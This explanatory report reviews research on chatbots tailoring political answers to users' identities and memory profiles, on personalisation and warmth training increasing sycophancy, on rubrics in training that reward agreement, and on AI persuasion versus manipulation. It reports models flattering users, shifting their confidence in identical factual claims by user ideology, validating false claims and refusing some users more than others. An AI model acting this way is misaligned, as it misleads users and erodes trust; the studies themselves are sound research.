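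The researchers wrote 2,700 user biographies, each combining a stated ideology with race, gender, age and education. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, by 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that models do not make strong political assumptions about users from their race or age alone. But the researchers tested biographies only with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the gaps would be as large in written answers.

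### Invented users and machine judges

Most of the evidence on written answers depends on LLM judges. Fu and colleagues had three volunteers from their lab rate 100 replies, and the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the volunteers', which means they account for only about two-fifths of the variation in the human ratings. The sample was a hard test because it came from the condition with both identity and opinion, where the judges had agreed with one another least. In POLI-SHIFT, the correlation was 0.85 on 200 answers, but the human raters were members of the research team.

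Judging errors affect an average over hundreds of replies less than a score for one reply, because random errors tend to cancel out. The finding that all 13 models moved towards the user's identity is therefore fairly secure, more so than the finding that a particular model moved 6.9 points against a user's stated opinion. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share. If all three judges treated a mention of small businesses as a sign of conservatism, they would overstate the shift for conservative users every time.

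Each test is also a single question and answer, usually with an instruction to take a position. In ordinary use, a chatbot can decline to answer, and it may do so more often for some users than for others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of POLI-SHIFT's biography prompts, and it failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) treated such refusals as results in themselves. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' systems. In each, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took a position that matched each user's politics, while Google's Gemma never took one. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but its answers did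 not move towards conservative views. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

All six systems adapted their answers to the user when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of mirroring. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave consistent answers to every user. Grok was the most accommodating to climate sceptics. These results suggest that chatbots mirror their users less uniformly than the forced-choice tests indicate, and that they mirror less on questions with settled answers.

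Timoneda's users were invented, like those in every other test here. Fu and colleagues think their results probably understate the shifts in real use, because a model might adapt more to the user over a long conversation. The results could also overstate the shifts, since few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their party, church and favourite news channel. A real profile may hold one political remark among dozens of notes about recipes and work. To find out, researchers have to use real accounts or, as in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, people's own conversation histories.

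## Do real accounts get politically different answers?

Unlike a laboratory test, a real account may contain little about the user's politics, and its answers come from a finished product rather than a bare model. Either difference could change how much a political answer depends on who is asking.

### The model and the product

Researchers usually reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a computer program send text and collect the reply, so they can run very large tests. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) combined 573 questions with 22 variations in wording and put the resulting 12,606 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*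 (Kulp, 2025).

Some variations added a sentence about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Every model's answers changed to some degree. In the researchers' initial analysis, Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT models. Answers changed most on the importance of the election, the candidates and campaign events. A change does not necessarily mean that the answer moved towards the user's side. Cen and colleagues also do not expect people to introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Answers also changed over the four months, sometimes abruptly and without an announced update.

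Some of the same researchers ran a similar project, the LLM Election Observatory, for the 2026 midterms. The team repeated a fixed set of questions every few days while varying the user's location, party and identity, as Abazorius (2026) explains in *Q&A*. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

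An API test usually leaves out the product's system prompt, web search and memory. Researchers can imitate these, but they can't see exactly what the company supplies.

Even without memory, a model's replies can differ greatly between the API and the chat website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half on ChatGPT's website. Research assistants scored the replies for faults, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for faults through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 had more faults on the website, but the difference was smaller.

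OpenAI's documentation describes those API models as a way to test how the chat versions behave, so the researchers had good reason to expect the two to match. They used temporary chats on the website to stop one conversation from influencing the next, so memory is an unlikely explanation for the gap. When they tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

Web search also differs between chatbots and their API counterparts. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, compared the websites the two cited in response to the same questions. ChatGPT's two versions had no website in common in 60.9% of comparisons, and Gemini's had none in 43.4%. The chatbot version of ChatGPT mostly cited reviews and editorial sites, while the API version relied more on manufacturers and brands. The audit covered shopping rather than politics, but a similar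 difference in sources for a question about a Senate candidate would give the model different material before any tailoring began.

These comparisons can't isolate the cause, because the two versions may differ in several ways. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) matched seven chat products to the closest API models and notes that companies generally don't reveal exactly which model version a product uses. An API test could therefore overstate or understate the stance shifts that product users would see.

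### One question, four answers

The most direct test so far comes from Princeton University. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the midterms, from 31 October to 3 November. All said they were US citizens, and all lived in states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa or Maine).

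Participants told the researchers about their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, so any information it had about a participant's politics came from that person's own use of it. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. Participants could read every answer and hide any part before sharing it.

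Some questions were about the Senate candidates' views, for example on corporate corruption, and others were about the government's record, such as the effects of its tariffs. In requests for voting advice, the user named their most important issue, such as living costs, and asked which candidate to choose. The rest were about local campaign news, including a Trump rally in Port Huron, Michigan.

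The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. One answer in each setting would not have been enough, because ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice. If a user asked once with memory and once without, and the second answer leaned further left, memory might be the reason, or the model might simply have picked different words. A second answer in each setting shows how much answers vary when nothing has changed. The researchers subtract that chance variation:

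memory effect = average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average gap between two answers in the same setting

Suppose the two memory-on answers score 0 and +1 for slant, and the two memory-off answers score −1 and 0. Pairing each memory-on answer with each memory-off answer gives gaps of 1, 0, 2 and 1 points, an average of 1. But the two answers within each condition also differ by 1 point, and subtracting that from the average gap gives an estimated memory effect of zero. Someone who saw only the +1 and −1 answers would have thought the effect was large. Four answers are too few to draw firm conclusions about one user, but chance differences average out across many users and questions.

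Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge saw all four answers together, in random order, without being told which ones used memory. A bias shared by both judges is less of a problem here than in most tests. If both wrongly treat some phrase as conservative, the error largely cancels out when answers with and without memory are compared, unless memory changes how often the phrase appears. The judges might still have recognised some tailored answers, for example if one mentioned the user's job.

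### Small shifts towards the user's party

Tailored and untailored answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two untailored answers did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and these figures imply it was about 0.8 points here.) With memory on, answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The evidence for this second result is weaker, because a shift this large would occur by chance less than one time in 20 if memory had no effect, compared with less than one time in 1,000 for the first result.

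In one published example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked how to vote, and the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. In another, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

Both answers moved towards the user's party, which made the Republican's answer more balanced and the Democrat's as one-sided as the scale allows. The Algorithms+Elections Project summarises its first result as "more partisan slant" in tailored answers, but the measure it describes shows only that their slant is different. If ChatGPT's default answers lean left, as most earlier tests found, a shift towards the user's party would often bring a Republican's answer closer to the middle.

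The judges found that ChatGPT outright told participants how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both answers came with memory on, but so did half of all the answers, so this would happen about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. McQue (2026) had reported on 2 November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were recommending candidates. Both accounts can be true, because rare recommendations still happen and other chatbots or questions may produce them more often.

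Memory changed answers most on questions about news. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and suggest that the shift came from what the answers emphasised, mainly because they had ruled out other explanations. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage that Tameez (2026) quotes in a Nieman Lab item of the same title.

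Memory is only one source of tailoring. Even with it off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the product. If those details affected answers both with memory on and with it off, comparing the two settings would not reveal their effect. The participants may also have been unusual, since many people wouldn't let researchers install an extension that uses their ChatGPT account.

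The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) republished it on 18 November with the same main results and a promise of a more complete report.

### What happens without repeated answers

The value of repeating questions is clearer when compared with an earlier test by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu. They also used ChatGPT itself, but with three new accounts and invented opinions. They asked six of their eight questions only once in each condition, and the other two twice.

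Some differences seem to match the personas' politics too closely to be chance. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and stronger border enforcement to the Republican persona with custom instructions, and renewable energy and education for girls to the Democratic one. It told every persona that voter registration should be necessary, but it discussed problems with the current system only for the Democratic personas and the neutral one.

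The overlap in vocabulary is less convincing evidence of tailoring. For each pair of answers, the researchers calculated the share of distinct words that appeared in both. On average, the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, shared 23% of their words, while the Republican and Democratic versions that used memory shared 24%. Answers written for the same politics were therefore no more alike than answers written for opposite politics. When the researchers repeated their request for news stories on another day, ChatGPT mostly chose different stories for the same persona. Word overlap is a crude measure, but without more repeats nobody can tell how much of the variation came from tailoring.

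The study did find one obstacle to political tailoring that a test with ready-made profiles would miss. ChatGPT had not saved the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes after 20 messages, or its concern about vaccines after 10. It argued against both views and saved them only when the researchers explicitly told it to. It saved the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes far more readily. OpenAI has since redesigned memory, so this may no longer happen. But a profile can only tailor answers to the views saved in it, and some views may be saved more easily than others.

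### Conversations that converge

*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, political scientists at Vanderbilt University, found a much larger effect. The researchers had language models play users with various political outlooks and hold conversations of several turns with each chatbot about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from the users' messages.

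The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations and became more agreeable and validating. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Sometimes a chatbot encouraged the user to act on those views in the real world.

The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. This is compatible with the Princeton result on sources, which concerned the pages ChatGPT cited in its own answers. Recommending an outlet may matter more in the long run than citing one, because it affects what the user reads after the chat ends.

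More worryingly, the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical factual claims, depending on the user's apparent ideology. For example, a chatbot might tell one person that the evidence for a vaccine's safety is strong and another that it is suggestive. The two answers can't both describe the evidence correctly, even though neither contains an invented fact. Timoneda's scripted conversations were more reassuring, since most of the systems he tested were consistent about climate change.

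Bisbee and colleagues' results also complicate a proposal from Cen, who led the study of the 2024 election. She told Kulp that a chatbot might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and add nuance through conversation with the user. That would avoid guessing the user's politics. But if chatbots drift towards users' views during a conversation, one that starts with a neutral answer may not stay neutral for long.

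### Why one effect is small and the other large

The 60–90% in the Vanderbilt audit is the share of conversations in which the chatbot moved towards the user, regardless of how far, while the Princeton figure is the average size of a shift. A rough conversion makes them easier to compare. If slant scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen memory-on answer leaned further towards the user's party than a randomly chosen memory-off answer about 53% of the time, where 50% means no effect. The Princeton effect still looks much smaller on this conversion, though the percentages aren't quite equivalent, because the Princeton one compares separate answers and the Vanderbilt one is based on changes in a chatbot's position during a conversation.

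The users differed as well. When an account rarely touches on politics, its memory contains little political information that could affect the answers, and including such accounts would bring the Princeton average closer to zero. Bisbee and colleagues gave every persona a political outlook, and some of these were extreme.

The simulated users also expressed their views in the conversation, so the chatbot could respond to those views even if the users never called themselves conservatives. Each further turn gave it another chance to agree. In the Princeton audit, by contrast, ChatGPT received a scripted question, and any political signal had to come from its record of the user.

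Ordinary political use seems closer to the Princeton questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that users sought information or asked for help with writing, editing or documents in 89.5% of their political messages. They expressed an opinion or made an argument in only a minority. The Vanderbilt results may therefore apply to a small share of political chats, though possibly the ones where mirroring does the most harm.

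Finally, the two audits covered different topics. A question about where a candidate stands on corruption has a largely factual answer, whereas a conversation about immigration leaves a chatbot more room for sympathy and agreement. The audits also took place months apart, and the companies may have changed their products in between. No published test has varied these factors one at a time on real accounts, so it isn't clear which matters most. One way to find out would be to have the Princeton participants continue with a scripted argument after the first answer, with memory on and off.

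### What a tenth of a standard deviation could do

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is asked, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. The audit measured changes in answers, not in readers' opinions, so it doesn't show whether a small shift could decide an election, even with that many people using AI. An answer that leans 0.1 points further to the right may not change a reader's mind at all.

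The shifts also go in opposite directions. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers each moved 0.10 standard deviations towards their own side, the gap between them would grow by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. The effects on the total vote would tend to cancel out, though not completely if one party's supporters used chatbots more or if the answers moved further for one party than the other.

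In a state with 5 million voters, 8–40% would be 400,000 to 2 million people. If tailoring changed the vote of one in every 1,000 of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, 400 to 2,000 votes would change. If 60% of those changes helped one party and 40% helped the other, the net gain would be roughly 80 to 400 votes, enough to decide only an extremely close race. Since tailored answers lean towards the party people already support, they are more likely to keep some voters from switching.

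The average may also come from a few large shifts. If one answer in 36 moved three points towards the user's party, as the Michigan answer did, and the rest did not move, the average would still be about 0.10 standard deviations. Most users would notice nothing, while a small group would get strongly partisan advice from an assistant they might take to be neutral. An even shift of 0.1 points in every answer would produce much the same average but be far less worrying, so the fuller report will need to show how the shifts were distributed.

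## Does knowing the user make an assistant agree when it should not?

Some political answers in the Princeton audit shifted towards the user's party. Such a shift isn't always clearly a fault, because many political questions have no correct answer. But users are also sometimes wrong, and an assistant that agrees with their mistakes serves them badly whatever their politics. A profile could make this more likely, because the assistant can infer from it what the user would like to hear.

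### When agreement is a fault

Suppose the woman with the ageing grandmother writes that a third-floor flat without a lift would be hard on her grandmother, and that her grandmother can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels well. The assistant should agree with the first claim but not the second. A test that counts every agreement as sycophancy would penalise agreement with either claim, so an assistant that contradicted everyone would get the best score.

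In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) aimed to avoid this problem by measuring inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their method therefore labels each of the user's claims before scoring the reply.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
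|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Partly true, but missing an important qualification | Cutting out all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Evidence could settle it but doesn't back it | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
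| Religious or value-based | Evidence is the wrong test | Marriage is sacred |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

An LLM judge then rates the reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and flags it if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. A reply can be flagged even if it doesn't explicitly agree with the user. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply mentions various theories and an ongoing debate. This counts as inappropriate agreement because it treats a settled question as open.

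Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and the judge matched their majority label on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the judge flagged a reply that the majority accepted. The study's rates are therefore probably a little too high, though this matters less for comparisons between conditions.

### A profile that fits the question

The team tested personalisation with 3,298 messages that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message contains a questionable claim and puts some pressure on the assistant to accept it. In one, a student has based a college application essay on a half-remembered statistic linking gender-inclusive housing to fewer mental health crises. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach.

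Fourteen models answered these messages under 13 conditions. In the baseline, a model saw only the message. In another condition, the system prompt also contained a one-paragraph profile of the person in whose voice the message was written, with nothing between the profile and the message. This matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The table shows six of them.

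| Model | No profile | Matched profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |

Models can show similarly small increases when given a user profile but differ widely in how often they agree inappropriately. Claude 4.6 Opus hardly ever did so, with or without a profile, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about half the time in both conditions.

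When the profile described a very different person, the rate rose by only 0.35 points, which could easily be chance. A paragraph about somebody is therefore not enough to make models more agreeable, and its content has to fit the message. When the models were instead given about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions, the rate fell by 1.45 points, so the amount of text can't explain the increase either.

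Past conversations had a smaller effect than profiles. Reading 32,000 tokens of the person's own chats raised the rate by 1.7 points, but reading someone else's raised it by 2.2. Personal chats seem to make models slightly more agreeable no matter whose they are, perhaps because of their friendlier style.

The profile also had less effect when the long technical text separated it from the message, adding 3.87 points instead of 6.97. This is a reason to worry about memory features that place a summary of the user close to each new question.

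The controls show that the fit between profile and message matters, but they don't show why. Claude 4.5 Opus was told to build each message around a trait of the user that would make disagreement awkward, such as professional expertise or political identity. A matched profile is therefore evidence for the trait the claim relies on. A model that reads that the user is a nurse may trust her too much on a medical question without trying to please her. A mismatched profile may contradict the message, which could make the model less likely to accept the claim than it would be with no profile.

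None of the messages contained a valid claim, so a model that challenged every user would have scored perfectly. The experiment can't show whether a profile also makes models more willing to accept valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect a smaller effect with real users than with invented ones.

How the user asked made a larger difference than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who signalled that they didn't want to be challenged, compared with 14% of those from people who invited criticism. The average effect of a profile was about 7 points whether a wrong answer could cause moderate or serious damage.

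### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used two weeks of real conversations in which 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a study chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts.

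The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose cases in which the forum had decided that the poster did. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" An LLM judge counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often this happened by default and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model had a student's full history or a short memory profile made from it.

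| Model | Default | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. This may be because a summary keeps personal details and leaves out homework questions and recipes. However, the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, while the prompt with the full conversations did not. The researchers suggest that this instruction may have influenced the models more than the information did, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

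GPT-5.1's result shows that a model can have a user's history without becoming more sycophantic, though GPT-5.1 still found no fault with the user in 41% of cases by default. Llama's figures are less reliable than the others because some of the long histories made it write nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of them.

Some models became more agreeable even when given conversations unrelated to the student. ChatGPT generated these conversations, which were mostly about general information and writing tasks. They raised the rate of agreement by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For Gemini, the increase was close to the effect of real histories. The Meta study found a small decrease after technical text, so the kind of text may matter. A test of personalisation therefore needs a control that resembles the user's conversations except for the personal details.

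The second half of the study was about politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. For each topic, the students saw two explanations in random order, one written with their history and one without, and rated how closely each reflected their own views on a four-point scale.

On average, chat history made no significant difference, but explanations did move towards the views of students whose politics the model could infer from it. Guesses that students called very accurate were associated with increases of about 0.4 points for Claude and a quarter of a point for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with cases where the model declined to guess. This fits the small average shift in the Princeton audit, where many accounts may have contained little about politics.

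The students rated the explanations themselves, and they can recognise their own views better than the LLM judges used in other tests. But they gave the two explanations different scores 48% of the time, including in some cases where the model couldn't describe their politics. Each student saw only one explanation of each kind, so some of these differences must be chance variation, which the Princeton researchers removed by repeating their questions.

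### Adviser or opponent

Whether a model gives in to the user may also depend on what the user asks it to do. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on personal advice, moral disputes and debates. They gave the models a randomly chosen description of the user, including details such as age, job and personality, and had an LLM judge compare each reply with one written without the description. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised reply half the time.

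The study assessed a reply's tone separately from its substance. On personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged or deferential in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. For example, someone who asks how to make a lazy flatmate wash up has assumed that the flatmate is lazy, and personalised replies were more likely to question that kind of assumption.

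In debates, the effect on substance was the opposite. With a description of the user, the model was more open to her position in 73% of comparisons, even though she had replied only "I strongly disagree with your argument" and offered no new argument of her own. In a check with one model, a description limited to demographic details had almost as large an effect as a full one, and neutral text had no effect.

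Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend its position over ten rounds. Giving it information about its opponent didn't make it abandon its position significantly more often, but it did so more often when the opponent's rebuttals drew on invented personal experience. An anecdote can be a relevant argument, so this result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than the response to a bare "I strongly disagree".

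One suggested explanation is that a model behaves like an adviser when asked for advice and like a peer in a debate, and that personal details strengthen whichever role it has. This is plausible, but nobody told the models what role they had, and debates differ from requests for advice in many other ways. The independence of the personalised advice may also be less admirable than it sounds, because the models often questioned the user's framing by explaining the problem in terms of the user's traits. A reply that treats anxiety as the problem may not help an anxious person who asks about a difficult manager.

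Kelley and Riedl took their moral disputes from the same Reddit forum as the study of students. In their study, the descriptions made replies warmer but didn't change whom the models blamed, whereas memory profiles in the study of students made three models much less willing to find fault. In both studies, the personal details had no particular connection to the dispute. One likely reason the results differ is that Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description. If so, a company's instruction to personalise could do more harm than the profile itself.

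### Costs beyond agreement

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for other side effects by testing 13 models with profiles that listed ten attributes, including age, job, health and preferences.

Giving the model a user profile narrowed its advice. For each request, the researchers listed options that would be useful to that particular user, then checked how many the model mentioned. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them without a profile and 34% with one. The missing options varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, often in line with stereotypes.

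Some models also brought up irrelevant personal details. On a scale where 100 means no needless references, adding a user profile lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 100 to 12, but GPT-5.4-mini's only to 97. Accuracy on ordinary tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge also fell by up to 4.3% for the three models tested on them.

The researchers found that profiles also increased sycophancy. When they reversed a preference in the user's profile, 95% of the replies they tested switched to the opposite side, which is strong evidence that the stated preference was driving the answer.

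It is less clear that following the user's preference was always wrong. For one of the two kinds of sycophancy it covers, the test by Wang and colleagues measures how far a reply moves from a general answer towards what the user prefers. With a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 49 out of 100 to about 1, the second lowest of the 13 models. In the Meta study, the same model with a matched profile agreed inappropriately with fewer than 2% of messages, one of the lowest rates. The two tests used different questions and profiles. They also measured different things, since a model can lean towards what a user likes and still refuse to endorse a false claim.

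### What human raters reward

A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which paid workers chose the more helpful reply; Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public voted on competing models' answers; and Meta's five-country Community Alignment dataset.

People chose the more agreeable reply slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, they chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The gap for inappropriate agreement was at most 2.3 points in any dataset.

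This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. There were exceptions, such as invalid claims about morals and relationships, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The result therefore depends on who is judging and what they were asked to do.

Small gaps could still have a large effect. If users in the training data are usually right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users in general. The researchers didn't train a model on these datasets, so they couldn't measure how much sycophancy the choices would produce.

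### When the judge is a machine

Companies also use LLM judges in place of human raters during training. These judges usually follow a rubric, a written list of what makes a good reply. If the rubric describes supportiveness as agreeing with the user, training will reward agreement even though nobody intended it.

To test this, the Meta team chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasised it and another that favoured its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The one for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

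The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, each with a different rubric. At each step, the model writes several replies to the same prompt and the judge scores them. Training makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reply's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four replies score 7, 7, 7 and 8. The last score is 0.75 above the mean, and dividing that by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives an advantage of about 1.7. If the scores were 1, 1, 1 and 10, the last reply's advantage would be the same. Because the formula only compares replies with one another, a judge with a slight but consistent preference for validation can influence a model about as much as a judge with a strong preference for it.

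After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral one. The rate was higher with the emphasising rubrics than with their opposites for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average gap grew steadily, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

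The researchers had deliberately picked values that would show the effect. When they tried 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. They also trained only one very small model. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often this happens when companies train commercial assistants.

### Training for warmth

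A friendly manner can cause similar trouble. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, and trained the models on the result. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

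The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Someone who tells a warm assistant about a bereavement before asking a medical question may therefore get a less reliable answer when she is less able to check it.

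The researchers also retrained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions were about as accurate as the originals or better, so it is unlikely that retraining had simply damaged the models. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a company that checked only those tests could miss the problem.

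The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) says in its headline that such chatbots tell people what they want to hear. That describes the results when users stated false beliefs, but the models trained for warmth also made more mistakes when users had given no opinion to agree with. The training must also have reduced accuracy in some way other than by making the models agree with users.

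Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects in the two models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. This matters for products that let users choose a friendlier personality, because these effects can occur without retraining the model.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether the personality a model takes on affects how often it agrees with users. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each model rate how agreeable each persona was. The models then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation, which has a maximum of 1, reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

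Shah and colleagues counted any agreement as sycophancy, whether or not the opinion was reasonable, and detected it largely through keywords. Their results are therefore better evidence of how often models agree than of how often they agree when they should not. The same nine models agreed less on average when playing a character than when acting as the ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time by default and 5% in character.

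## Does personal information make a chatbot more persuasive?

An assistant can use a user's profile to move towards the user's opinion, which is sycophancy, or to try to persuade the user of a conclusion that someone else has chosen.

### Pleasing a user and moving one

Suppose the woman with the ageing grandmother is inclined to let her grandmother move in. An assistant that adapts to please the woman will give reasons to agree, but one run by a chain of care homes may tailor its answers to change her mind. If it has stored the fact that she lives on the third floor, it can point out that the stairs would keep her grandmother indoors.

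There is nothing wrong with that argument if the assistant is open about whom it works for. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Exploiting someone's guilt, fear or loneliness can also bypass their judgement without a lie, and it is reasonable to call that manipulation too. The assistant would be manipulating the woman if it invented a waiting list that closes on Friday, or played on her guilt at having missed her grandfather's last days.

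Personal information can help an assistant persuade someone honestly, and an assistant can manipulate people without it, for example by inventing a statistic. Tailoring is worrying because a profile may reveal which reasons will appeal to a user and which weaknesses an assistant could exploit. The user may not know that a developer, an advertiser or a government has told the assistant what to argue for. She may also be less wary of an assistant that usually agrees with her, since people tend to like flattering answers.

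### The debate experiment and its correction

Microtargeting means choosing a persuasive message based on the recipient's personal characteristics. It seemed to work strikingly well in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

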